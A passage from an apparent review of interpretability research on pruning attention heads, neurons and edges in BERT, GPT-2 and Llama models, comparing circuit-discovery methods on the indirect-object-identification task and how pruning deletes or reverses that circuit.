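Some of the early results reflect the scoring method more than the model. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, instead learn which K heads to keep, where the user chooses K. Each head has a learned importance. The method adds random noise to it, giving r_h, and then picks K heads one after another. So that gradient descent can work, each pick is soft and gives head h the share

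g_h = exp(r_h/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

After each pick, the method adds log(1 − g_h) to r_h, which makes a head with a large share unlikely to get another. Each head's switch is the sum of its K shares. Lowering the temperature τ during training pushes each share towards 0 or 1.

With the fine-tuned weights frozen and 24 of BERT's 144 heads left, this method kept MNLI accuracy above 70%, while pruning by Michel and colleagues' score left it below 50%. BERT therefore needed fewer heads than the 2019 results suggested. When Li and colleagues trained the weights and the switches together, 12 heads were enough to stay within 5.5 points of the full model. But in that run the choice of heads settled after about 14,000 steps, and accuracy then kept rising as the model adapted to them, so only the frozen version measures what the heads could already do.

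Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with heads that can replace each other. Put the heads in a random order and switch them on one by one. The Shapley value of head h is its average contribution over all orders,

φ_h = average of V(A ∪ {h}) − V(A)

where A is the set of heads already on and V is the model's accuracy. Suppose either of two heads is enough to raise accuracy from 50% to 90%. Removing one of them from the full model costs nothing, so a test of single removals rates both as useless. In the Shapley calculation, each adds 40 points when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so each gets 20. The values can also be negative, and *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) uses this to find heads that harm a multilingual model.

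Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, computed Shapley values for attention heads on 67 grammatical constructions in BERT and RoBERTa. An exact calculation would need 2^144 evaluations, so they sampled random orders and ignored cases with fewer than half the heads on. They grouped constructions with similar values and removed the ten highest-scoring heads for each construction, without retraining. In three of the six groups they tested in BERT, this did significantly more damage to constructions in the same group than to others. Random groupings gave such a result in only 2 of 125 trials. This is evidence that BERT was using those heads for related constructions, though they warn that setting a head to zero can do damage of its own.

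### Stability of head masks

*Picking the Underused Heads* (2023) also reports that head importance scores in BART-large, another text model, changed with the seed and the learning rate, so it averages the scores over runs. Averaging gives a steadier ranking but can hide that each run relied on different heads.

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) tested stability on frozen models, so only the mask search differed between seeds. They trained a soft switch for each head in four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters. For each task, they continued the search twice from the same starting point, once with a penalty that pushed switches on and once with a penalty that pushed them off. They classified heads that stayed on under both penalties as helpful and heads that stayed off under both as harmful.

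Over ten seeds, 84% of heads were helpful or harmful at least once. On grammar and common-sense questions, fewer than 5% were helpful in all ten runs, with one exception at 19%. On mathematics, between 18% and 38% were. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads, with little overlap, that are each sufficient for a task. Comparing "at least once" with "every time" over ten runs exaggerates the instability, since some noise in the search would also produce a gap. Still, the result shows that head masks can differ a great deal for the same model, so the existence of several sufficient sets is a plausible explanation for the unstable masks in BERT.

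Some head masks are stable across seeds. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), five seeds selected identical heads in each of three settings with a deterministic arrangement. In a fourth setting, with a random arrangement, the listed sets from three seeds shared between 56% and 86% of their combined heads. The agreement in the deterministic settings may be perfect partly because there was little for the seed to change.

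Comparing masks between separately trained models is harder, because the same kind of head can appear in different places. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) studied heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia, a family of language models trained with several seeds. These heads appeared at about the same point in training, after roughly 1,000 steps, but their positions varied.

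Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, allowed for this by matching each head to the most similar one in the same layer of another model. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of attention patterns fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The residual stream was more stable than the heads, but Bali and colleagues measured it differently, so the comparison is rough. Training with a form of weight decay, which keeps weights small, made the heads of the deeper models considerably more stable and barely affected performance.

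## Finding task circuits in GPT-2 with weight, edge and node masks

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the Mary-and-John task for which Wang and colleagues proposed their circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small. In one prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango at a bar, and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". IOI has since become a standard test, and researchers have used masks on weights, edges, heads and neurons to find circuits for it in the same model. Most of this work measures accuracy as the share of prompts where the right name scores higher than the repeated one, so guessing gives 50%.

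### Masks on edges

Take a transformer with a single layer, in which x is the input, h₁ and h₂ are heads and f is the MLP. Its output is

x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + f(x + h₁(x) + h₂(x))

Each head's output appears twice, once in the final sum and once in what the MLP reads. An edge mask has a separate switch for each appearance. Turning off the edge from h₁ to f gives

x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + f(x + h₂(x))

so the head still affects the output directly but no longer through the MLP. A node mask would have to remove the head from both places. A weight-level mask can't generally do this either, because the weights through which the MLP reads h₁ also read x and h₂.

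In GPT-2 small, researchers usually give each head separate edges into its query, key and value, which makes 32,491 edges in all. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues trained hard concrete switches on all of these edges together. Like the switches of Haider and colleagues, each switch mixes a component's real and corrupted outputs, but the mix is set separately for each component that reads it. Each component therefore reads its own version of the residual stream, so the software has to store every earlier output separately instead of keeping one running sum. Training had trouble reaching high sparsity with edge switches alone, so Bhaskar and colleagues gave each component another switch that turns off all its outgoing edges at once.

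KL divergence measures how faithful a circuit is to the full model, and is 0 when both give every possible next word the same probability. With 200 training prompts and 3.4% of the edges left, edge pruning reached 0.25 on IOI in 46 minutes. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests edges one by one and drops those with little effect. It reached 0.92 in just over five hours. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which ranks all edges by a gradient estimate, took 21 seconds but reached only 3.47.

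Edge pruning also works on CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.9 million edges. Bhaskar and colleagues found two circuits for evaluating logical expressions, one from prompts with instructions and one from prompts with worked examples. The circuits had 1,041 and 1,464 edges, and each came within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy. They shared 653 edges, about 1,700 times the number expected by chance, and each scored about 75% on the other's prompts.

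### Few weights but nearly every node

An edge mask leaves all the weights inside a component in place. DiscoGP, introduced in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024), trains a switch for every weight and every edge together. Its loss favours circuits that give the full model's answer and penalises the share of weights and edges kept. Another term pushes the rest of the model, with the circuit removed, towards choosing between the possible answers at random. DiscoGP sets the weights and edges it removes to zero.

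The table compares DiscoGP with several simpler masks on IOI. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the model's accuracy with the circuit removed.

| What the mask switches | Weights kept | Nodes kept | Edges kept | Accuracy | Without the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 71.05 | 83.9 | 100 | 99.2 | 57.8 |
| Weights | 1.87 | 93.6 | 100 | 98.4 | 50.0 |
| Edges | 100 | 19.0 | 2.97 | 100 | 57.5 |
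| Edges, chosen by ACDC | 100 | 28.8 | 2.45 | 51.6 | 50.6 |
| Weights and edges (DiscoGP) | 1.79 | 17.3 | 2.03 | 100 | 49.2 |

The published version, *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2025), uses the term "sheaf" for a circuit that works with everything else set to zero. It drops the node column but gives the same weight and edge densities. In the last column, the figures for the weight-level and edge masks are nearly swapped, at 57.5 and 49.9 respectively. DiscoGP's figure is still 49.2, but this is weak evidence of completeness because the training loss optimizes for that result.

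The weight-level mask removed 98% of the weights but only 6.4% of the nodes. At a density of 1.87%, a neuron with 768 inputs keeps about 14. If the mask removed weights at random, a neuron's chance of losing all 768 would be (1 − 0.0187)^768, or about 1 in 2 million. GPT-2 small has 36,864 hidden neurons in its MLPs, so probably none would lose all its inputs.

The nodes in the table are much larger than neurons. Yu and colleagues count each MLP as one node and split each head into query, key, value and output nodes. A head's query matrix has 49,152 weights, about 900 of which would remain at this density. The nodes that disappeared can't have done so by chance, so the search must have emptied them because the task didn't need them.

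Edge masks remove nodes more easily than weight masks do because a node has far fewer edges than weights. A query in the seventh layer has 79 incoming edges, and a random mask that kept 2.97% of edges would remove all 79 about 9% of the time. A node also drops out when no path connects it to the output. However, on factual questions, such as naming a country's capital, DiscoGP kept 80.8% of the nodes with only 2.09% of the edges.

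DiscoGP's IOI circuit has few nodes, but 1.79% of GPT-2 small's weights is still about 1.5 million numbers.

### Shared edges and separate weights

DiscoGP identifies both the weights and the edges in a task's circuit, so one can compare how much each overlaps between tasks. Two of the tasks test whether the model picks the right reflexive pronoun. One tests gender, as in "Katherine can't help herself" rather than "himself", and the other tests number, as in "Susan revealed herself" rather than "themselves". Of the edges found in either circuit, 18.3% were in both, compared with only 0.91% of the weights.

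Yu and colleagues suggest that edges determine how the model carries out a task, while weights store the information it needs. Because the sentences are so similar, the model can use much the same route for both tasks, but it needs different information for gender than for number.

At the densities they report for the two circuits, random masks would share about 1.3% of the edges and 0.7% of the weights. The edge overlap is therefore real, while the weight overlap is close to chance. As with the modularity masks, though, two searches for the same function can also keep different weights, and the table of overlaps includes no comparison between two searches on the same task. (Some of its weight counts must also be wrong, since they imply that the number circuit is larger than the union of that circuit and another one.)

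*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with DiscoGP, trained edge masks with an extra penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. For the gender task, this produced two circuits with accuracies of 96.0% and 95.3% that shared only 6.2% of their edges. Two circuits for the same task can thus overlap less than circuits for different tasks, so edge overlap isn't a reliable measure of how similar two tasks are.

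Yu and colleagues also combined pairs of circuits, keeping everything in either one. The combined circuit for gender and number scored 94% on gender and 98% on number, compared with 99% and 100% for the separate circuits. So the two sets of weights at least don't disrupt each other much.

### Switches at several levels

Haider and colleagues gave neurons their own switches, and trained them together with switches for heads and whole sublayers. They first posted the method in December 2025, as *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*. Each layer of GPT-2 small gets 4,622 switches:

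- one for attention and one for the MLP
- 12 for the heads
- 768 for neurons inside attention
- 3,072 for the MLP's hidden neurons
- 768 for the values the MLP adds to the residual stream, which they call its output neurons

This method uses about 55,000 switches in all, compared with 85 million for a weight-level mask. Its loss rewards the circuit for matching the full model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary and for scoring the right answer above the wrong one by a set margin. The method rescales the sparsity penalty at each level so that the thousands of neuron switches don't outweigh the few sublayer switches.

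After training, switching off a part also switches off everything inside it. If an MLP's switch is off, all its neurons count as removed, whatever values their own switches reached. This rule affects the neuron counts but not what the circuit computes, because the MLP's entire output already comes from the corrupted prompt. On IOI, the search removed six of the 12 MLPs and with them half of all hidden neurons. In the other six, it kept 53% of the hidden neurons. The reported total of 73.6% of hidden neurons removed includes both those in the removed MLPs and those removed from the remaining ones.

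Haider and colleagues compared their method with edge pruning, EAP and DiscoGP on IOI, a pronoun task and a greater-than task. In the pronoun task, the model continues "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". In the greater-than task, it is given the year a war began and has to complete a later year for its end. The figures below are percentages, except for KL divergence.

| Task and method | Heads removed | MLPs removed | Hidden neurons removed | KL divergence | Accuracy |
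|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, edge pruning | 43.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.169 | 95.2 |
| IOI, DiscoGP | 59.0 | 0 | 0 | 6.687 | 93.1 |
| IOI, multi-granular | 76.4 | 50.0 | 73.6 | 0.466 | 95.8 |
| Pronouns, edge pruning | 72.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.070 | 98.8 |
| Pronouns, DiscoGP | 13.9 | 0 | 0 | 5.090 | 95.2 |
| Pronouns, multi-granular | 77.8 | 75.0 | 91.1 | 0.337 | 98.4 |
| Greater-than, edge pruning | 75.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.044 | 97.0 |
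| Greater-than, DiscoGP | 70.8 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 2.812 | 61.5 |
| Greater-than, multi-granular | 93.8 | 50.0 | 90.9 | 0.048 | 99.2 |

The multi-granular circuits have the fewest heads, MLPs and neurons on every task, and they are about as accurate as those from edge pruning or slightly more accurate. However, they match the full model's output less closely, with a KL divergence 2.8 times as high on IOI and 4.8 times as high on pronouns, though nearly the same on greater-than. Two circuits can therefore pick the right name equally often but give other words quite different probabilities.

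The multi-granular circuits also look less compact by edge count. Haider and colleagues assumed that all surviving nodes remain connected to each other, which overstates the number of edges. Under this assumption, their IOI circuit kept 6.3% of the edges, compared with 5.2% for edge pruning and 1.5% for DiscoGP. When they then trained switches for the edges between surviving nodes, the share fell to 2.9%.

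### Counting the baselines' nodes

Edge pruning has no neuron masks, so Haider and colleagues needed a rule for which nodes counted as removed. They counted a node as removed only if it was an "island", with no edges coming in or going out. They counted a head as part of the circuit only if its value input survived. They then searched backwards from the output and dropped any nodes the search didn't reach.

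By this rule, an MLP with a single edge in and a single edge out counts as fully present, including all 3,072 of its hidden neurons. The zeros for edge pruning therefore show that every MLP kept some connection, but not that every neuron is necessary for the circuit. The abstract's claim of pruning 59.8% more neurons in the least favourable case appears to be the difference between 59.9% and DiscoGP's 0.1% of MLP output neurons on IOI. The large gap is unsurprising because neither edge pruning nor DiscoGP has a mask for whole neurons.

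DiscoGP's 0.1% is nine of the 9,216 output neurons, and DiscoGP emptied none of the hidden neurons. This agrees with the calculation for random weight masks. In the attention heads that DiscoGP kept, however, only half the neurons were still active. The calculation assumes that the mask spreads its cuts evenly, which it clearly did not do in attention. So weight-level sparsity can empty neurons when the search concentrates its cuts, but it doesn't do so reliably.

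### Different shapes for different tasks

The three multi-granular circuits in GPT-2 small differ in where their parts lie. Layers are numbered from 0 to 11.

| Task | Layers with attention | Layers with an MLP | Heads | Hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 | 0, 1, 5, 6, 8, 11 | 34 | 9,735 |
| Pronouns | 0, 3–11 | 0, 3, 7 | 32 | 3,291 |
| Greater-than | 0, 6–9 | 0, 1, 8–11 | 9 | 3,366 |

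Haider and colleagues conclude that IOI depends mainly on MLPs spread through the model, while the pronoun task uses a few MLPs and a small amount of attention in most layers. They describe the greater-than task as skipping the middle of the model, since its circuit includes nothing from layers 2 to 5.

They also say that most MLPs are essential for IOI, while most can be removed for greater-than, but both circuits keep six MLPs. Inside those MLPs, the IOI circuit keeps nearly three times as many hidden neurons, a difference that a mask over whole MLPs could have missed.

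Layers 2 to 5, which the greater-than circuit is described as skipping, still run and add their outputs to the residual stream, but those outputs come from the corrupted prompt, in which the war starts in a different year. The result shows that these layers' outputs don't need to depend on the year, but not that the model could do the task without them. Testing that would require removing the layers and supplying nothing in their place.

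### Larger models and other seeds

Haider and colleagues ran their method, but none of the others, on two Llama models. On IOI, the circuit kept 58 of 512 heads and 12 of 16 MLPs in Llama 3.2-1B, and 92 of 1,024 heads and 23 of 32 MLPs in Llama 3.1-8B. In both models, the search removed attention from about 56% of the layers. (The summary table gives 43.8% for the smaller model, which is the share of layers that kept attention.) Most of the remaining heads were in the later layers.

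On the pronoun task the circuits were sparser, and the search removed attention from 10 of 16 layers in the smaller model and 24 of 32 in the larger. Haider and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are more redundant. Their figures for heads and sublayers support this, but those for neurons are mixed. On IOI, the larger model kept 35% of its MLP output neurons and the smaller one kept 24%.

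They also examined what the surviving heads in Llama 3.2-1B do. Some attend to the correct name and raise its score, while others lower the score of the repeated name, much like heads in the GPT-2 circuit that Wang and colleagues found. The labels are not entirely consistent. The paper describes heads 6 and 13 of layer 15 as attending to the repeated name in one passage and to the correct name in another.

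The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, shows how switches at different levels can interact. The search removed attention from 44 layers but kept all 25 heads in each of the other four. The circuit reproduced the full model's output very closely, with a KL divergence of 0.0047. But its 100 heads may not all be necessary, because the search may have reduced the sparsity penalty by removing whole sublayers without removing individual heads from the ones it kept.

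To check stability, Haider and colleagues repeated the IOI search on Llama 3.2-1B with five different seeds for the switches. The selected heads and the number of neurons per layer were highly consistent. Only the switches' starting values changed between runs, so the results show that the search usually reaches the same circuit when the other choices are fixed. A different circuit might still perform the task equally well.

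Edge masks can vary much more. Chen and colleagues ran DiscoGP's edge search on IOI 20 times from random starts. The circuits averaged 99.95% accuracy and had about 990 edges each, but only 20 edges appeared in all of them. With the overlap penalty, they found two circuits that both scored 100% and shared 4.1% of their edges, about twice the overlap expected by chance.

The loss affects how much the circuits vary. Chen and colleagues also ran edge pruning on IOI with different seeds. Any two circuits shared at least 34% of their edges when the loss compared the circuit's probabilities with the full model's over the whole vocabulary, but the lowest overlap was 6.4% when the loss depended only on the answer. Haider and colleagues' loss includes the whole vocabulary, which may partly explain why their circuits were stable.

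### Zeros or corrupted inputs

Yu and colleagues and Haider and colleagues disagree about what the model should receive in place of a removed part. Yu and colleagues hold that zero is the strictest test because it leaves no information behind, while an output from a similar prompt might still help the circuit. To show this, they measured the cosine similarity between what each edge carries on the real prompt and what replaces it (1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction). On IOI, the similarity was 0.996 for corrupted prompts, 0.943 for averages and 0.597 for unrelated sentences. Wang and colleagues had found that zeros gave noisy results, which Yu and colleagues attribute to weaknesses in the circuits rather than to zeroing itself.

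Haider and colleagues argue that replacing the outputs of removed parts with zeros or averages puts the model into states that never occur in normal use. The search may then select parts that compensate for the damage, or build a new solution, as masks do in random networks. If the replacement values come from a corrupted prompt instead, a circuit that succeeds must contain parts that distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. Bhaskar and colleagues also used corrupted prompts to keep the model's internal sums within their usual range.

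Whether the parts outside the circuit are replaced with activations from corrupted inputs or with zeros also affects what the circuit has to compute. Suppose the model needs the sum a + b, where a depends on which name is repeated and b is the same for every IOI prompt. With corrupted inputs, the parts outside the circuit still supply b, so the circuit only has to supply a, whereas with zeros it has to supply both. A circuit found with corrupted inputs therefore shows which parts carry the difference between two prompts, while one found with zeros is a set of parts that can do the task alone.

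ACDC found larger circuits with zeros than with corrupted inputs, as one would expect. When Chen and colleagues ran it on IOI with the same threshold for both replacements, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges and 87.5% accuracy with zeros, compared with 353 edges and 90.8% with corrupted inputs. But when Yu and colleagues retrained DiscoGP with averages in place of zeros, its circuit grew slightly, to 2.14% of the weights and 2.49% of the edges. Size also depends on the sparsity penalty, so size alone doesn't show how demanding a replacement is.

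The similarity figures don't settle the dispute either. A corrupted IOI prompt changes only one name, so most of each vector should stay the same. The small part that changes may determine the answer, and cosine similarity can't show whether it does.

Chen and colleagues' smallest IOI circuit supports the concern about new solutions. It has three edges, and it gave the right name in 86.7% of cases with everything else set to zero. The edges run from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from that MLP to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. The head's query and key receive no input, so its attention can't depend on the words and it should average over them all.

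Wang and colleagues had found that, in the full model, this head lowers the score of the name it attends to, which is usually the right one. If it lowers the score of every name in the average, the repeated name loses about twice as much because it occurs twice, which leaves the right name with the higher score. This would explain how such a small circuit can do the task by counting names. The circuit passes a strict test of whether it can do the task alone, but it would then be a poor description of how GPT-2 does it.

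Corrupted inputs don't rule out new solutions. A model that mixes neuron activations from two prompts is also in an unusual state. Haider and colleagues set about 55,000 switches using 200 IOI prompts, then tested the circuits on 1,000 others. This guards against memorised answers but not against a shortcut that works for every IOI prompt. Even masks with corrupted inputs had some success in the scrambled-model control by Conmy and colleagues.

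### Comparing the two papers

These choices make it hard to tell which method found the better circuit. DiscoGP's IOI circuit has a KL divergence of 0.020 in Yu and colleagues' table and 6.687 in Haider and colleagues'. Most of this gap probably comes from the measure. Yu and colleagues compare only the probabilities of the possible answers, while Haider and colleagues compare the whole vocabulary. DiscoGP's loss does not reward getting the other words right, and because everything outside the circuit is set to zero, nothing else keeps their probabilities close to the full model's. The multi-granular method trains on the whole-vocabulary measure, and the corrupted prompt supplies much of what the output needs.

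DiscoGP's accuracy also differs between the papers, 100% in one and 93.1% in the other, but they use different sentence templates. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is limited because DiscoGP replaces removed parts with zeros. Comparing only node counts or only edge counts would not solve this problem, because the choice of replacement affects which parts a circuit needs.

A fair comparison would train both kinds of mask with the same prompts, loss and replacement, and then test every circuit with both replacements. The result for ACDC shows why the last step matters. ACDC selects edges using corrupted inputs, but when Yu and colleagues tested its IOI circuit with zeros, it scored 51.6%, close to chance. It is unclear how much of the failure came from the change of replacement, because Bhaskar and colleagues found that ACDC's sparsest IOI circuits also did badly with corrupted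 inputs.

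## Removing heads or neurons from GPT-2 and inspecting a known circuit

The circuit searches in GPT-2 look for a mask that preserves performance on one task. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) instead pruned GPT-2 small by general rules that ignore the task, then examined the effect on the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. Some masks removed the heads that supply the answer. Another left every head of the circuit in place, but the model then preferred the wrong name more than four times out of five.

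### The 26 heads

In the Mary-and-John prompt, the circuit detects that John occurs twice, directs later heads' attention away from John, and copies the remaining name. Below, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both numbered from 0.

| Role | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Pass information about each token to the next one |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
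| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the repetition using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from John |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Raise the score of the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Compensate when the name movers are missing |

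A name mover copies whichever name it attends to, and the S-inhibition heads largely determine which name it attends to. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from a sentence in which Mary and John had swapped roles. The score for Mary minus the score for John fell from 3.55 to −3.16 because the name movers, whose weights were unchanged, now copied John.

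When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the score fell by only 5%. Other heads compensated, and they labelled eight of these backup name movers. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, while others attend equally to both names or more to John. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured a drop of 0.28 from a baseline of 2.57 after removing the name movers. Removing the backups too did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone barely picks out the backups.

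Wang and colleagues suspected that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation in models trained without dropout. On IOI, part of the compensation comes from the negative name movers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, showed that one of these, head 10.7, mainly lowers the score of a word the model is already predicting if it appeared earlier in the text. Without the name movers there is less to suppress, and the two negative heads account for 39% of the recovery. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating parts already oppose the signal in the intact model, rather than switching on after damage, and that removing the signal lifts this opposition. Seven of the ten IOI heads they could test fit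 this account.

### Splitting the score by head

Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured each head's part in the answer with direct logit attribution. It relies on the final residual stream r being a sum, r = c₁ + c₂ + …, with one term for each head and MLP and one for the embeddings. Leaving out some constants in the last LayerNorm, the difference between the two names' scores is

w · r / σ = w · c₁ / σ + w · c₂ / σ + …

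where w is the difference between the vectors that the model uses to score "Mary" and "John", and σ is the spread by which LayerNorm divides. Each term on the right is one component's contribution.

In the intact model, the average difference was 2.942. The name movers contributed +3.576, of which head 9.9 supplied 2.247. The negative name movers contributed −2.094, the backups +0.427 and the S-inhibition heads +0.384. The three earlier groups contributed close to zero each.

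Direct logit attribution counts only what a head writes directly to the output, so a head with a contribution near zero can still be important. For example, removing the three duplicate-token heads from Wang and colleagues' isolated circuit cut its score from 3.1 to 0.6. Attribution can also mislead when a later component erases what an earlier one wrote, as Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) showed in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*.

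The method also holds σ fixed, although removing a head changes it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the attributions of GPT-2 small's heads with the effect of subtracting each head and recomputing σ. On ordinary text, the two differed by an average of 49% of the effect's size. They measured the score of the correct next token, so the error may not be the same for the difference between two names' scores.

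### Twelve pruned models

Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the MLPs' hidden neurons by setting their weights to zero. They did not retrain the model afterwards. For magnitude pruning, they scored each head by the size of its query weights and each neuron by the size of its incoming weights, then removed those with the lowest scores across the whole model. For random pruning, they removed the same share from every layer.

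The table gives the results for IOI and the greater-than task. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, here simple stories, so lower is better.

| Parts removed | IOI score difference | IOI accuracy (%) | Greater-than accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.942 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 11.5 |
| Heads by magnitude, 30% | 0.200 | 51.4 | 66.1 | 23.4 |
| Heads by magnitude, 50% | −0.199 | 45.7 | 53.5 | 41.2 |
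| Heads by magnitude, 70% | −0.113 | 47.9 | 17.7 | 83.8 |
| Heads at random, 30% | −0.706 | 36.4 | 49.9 | 140.1 |
| Heads at random, 50% | −0.593 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 140.7 |
| Heads at random, 70% | −0.242 | 41.6 | 8.2 | 538.4 |
| Neurons by magnitude, 30% | −2.475 | 17.7 | 0.2 | 74.6 |
| Neurons by magnitude, 50% | −1.318 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 262.3 |
| Neurons by magnitude, 70% | −0.692 | 42.2 | 0.0 | 18,934 |
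| Neurons at random, 30% | −0.896 | 35.6 | 33.8 | 102.1 |
| Neurons at random, 50% | −0.502 | 38.2 | 0.0 | 300.5 |
| Neurons at random, 70% | −0.038 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 1,126 |

Removing 30% of the neurons in GPT-2 small removes about 17 million weights, while removing 30% of the heads removes about 8.5 million, so equal percentages don't mean equal amounts of damage.

### A deleted circuit

Many of the circuit's late heads were among those with the smallest query weights. With half of all heads removed by magnitude, the name movers, negative name movers and backups all contributed exactly zero, and accuracy was 45.7%, slightly below chance. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute this accuracy to computation outside the circuit that happens to favour the right name, but chance is enough to explain it.

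At 30% pruning, ten of the circuit's 26 heads were gone. Head 9.9 remained and still gave 54% of its attention to the correct name and 8% to the repeated one. Yet the name-mover heads as a group kept only 9% of their original contribution, so a normal-looking attention pattern doesn't guarantee a normal effect on the output.

### A reversed circuit

Removing MLP neurons can change what attention heads contribute, even though it deletes no heads. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of the neurons, the name mover heads' contribution fell from +3.576 to −1.102, and that of the backup name mover heads fell from +0.427 to −0.511. Accuracy fell to 17.7%, the lowest of the twelve models.

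Faumi and Sumanathilaka's explanation is that the name movers still copy a name, but the damaged residual stream directs them to the wrong one. Head 9.6 gave 5% of its attention to the correct name and 65% to the repeated one, while head 9.9 gave them 12% and 60%. A head that did not distinguish between the names would give the repeated name about twice as much attention, since it occurs twice, but head 9.6 gave it nearly 13 times as much.

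The role-swapping experiment supports this explanation, because it produced the same reversal by changing only what the name movers received. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also measured the influence of the S-inhibition heads on the name movers and found that it had dropped by 117%, so it had changed sign. A more direct test would be to restore the name movers' original inputs and check whether they copy the right name again.

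The negative name movers' contribution switched from −2.094 to about +0.48. The paper lists this among the ways the circuit now harms accuracy, but a positive contribution favours the right name. Copy suppression would explain the switch, because if the name movers now predict John, heads that suppress the predicted name will lower John's score.

The redirected heads explain only part of the failure. Together, the name movers, backups, negative name movers and S-inhibition heads contributed about −1.05 to a total of −2.475, so more than half of the preference for the wrong name came from elsewhere in the model. One possible source is a bias towards names seen more often in training. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026), a companion study by Faumi and Sumanathilaka, found no component that acts as a name mover in DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate GPT-2, yet that model scored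 35.2% on IOI, well below chance. They suggest, without testing it, that this bias may be the reason. If so, several of the scores between 30% and 45% in the table could come from the same bias and are weak evidence of a reversed circuit. The 17.7% result is more convincing because the attention figures support it.

### Which neurons caused it

The paper is inconsistent about why magnitude pruning did more harm than random pruning. Its method removes the neurons with the smallest incoming weights, but it explains the harm by claiming that magnitude pruning "preferentially removes the largest MLP neurons", which the attention heads depend on.

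How the removed neurons were distributed across layers may matter more. Random pruning removed 30% of the neurons in every layer, whereas magnitude pruning ranked all neurons together and could have removed most of the neurons in one layer and few in another. The paper gives no counts per layer, but it includes indirect evidence from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct the intact model's residual stream from a small number of features. At layer 1, the reconstruction error rose from 0.44 to 155.87 after magnitude pruning but only to 0.69 after random pruning, so the damage from magnitude pruning started very early in the network.

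Wang and colleagues had already found that knocking out the first MLP alone reverses the sign of the IOI score, while knocking out any other single MLP has little effect. McDougall and colleagues treat the first MLP's output as the model's "effective embedding" of a word. If magnitude pruning removed much of that MLP, later heads would have lost much of their information about which name was which.

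### Surviving the mask

The neuron-level mask does not cover head 9.9, and removing the neurons leaves the head's weights unchanged. But it changes the head's input, so the head goes from being the strongest source of the right answer to attending mostly to the wrong name.

The same thing can happen when pruning removes whole heads. Removing 30% of the heads at random also took out some early heads that feed the name movers. The surviving name movers and backups then contributed −0.32 and −0.26, and accuracy fell to 36.4%. Magnitude pruning at 30% left accuracy at 51.4%, apparently because it removed more of the output heads. So whether pruning deletes or reverses the circuit depends on which components survive and whether their inputs survive too.

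For circuit searches, this means that finding a known name mover in a mask doesn't show that it acts as a name mover there. One has to measure its attention and contribution again with the mask applied. (Nodes in weight-sparse transformers can change role after pruning as well.)

### What perplexity misses

The model with the reversed circuit has a perplexity of 74.6, better than the 140.1 of the model that lost 30% of its heads at random. But it does worse on IOI, with a score difference of −2.475 compared with −0.706. As magnitude pruning removed more neurons, perplexity rose from 74.6 to 18,934 while IOI accuracy rose from 17.7% to 42.2%. Accuracy rose because the heavily pruned model was losing its preference for either name, not because it was recovering the ability to do the task.

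Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that standard measures can hide this kind of damage. The perplexity ranking does hide it, although a perplexity of 74.6 is over six times the intact model's and clearly indicates damage. Their statement that accuracy obscures the reversal is too strong, because an accuracy of 17.7% on a choice between two names is far below chance and shows a systematic error even without inspecting the model's internals.

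### The greater-than circuit

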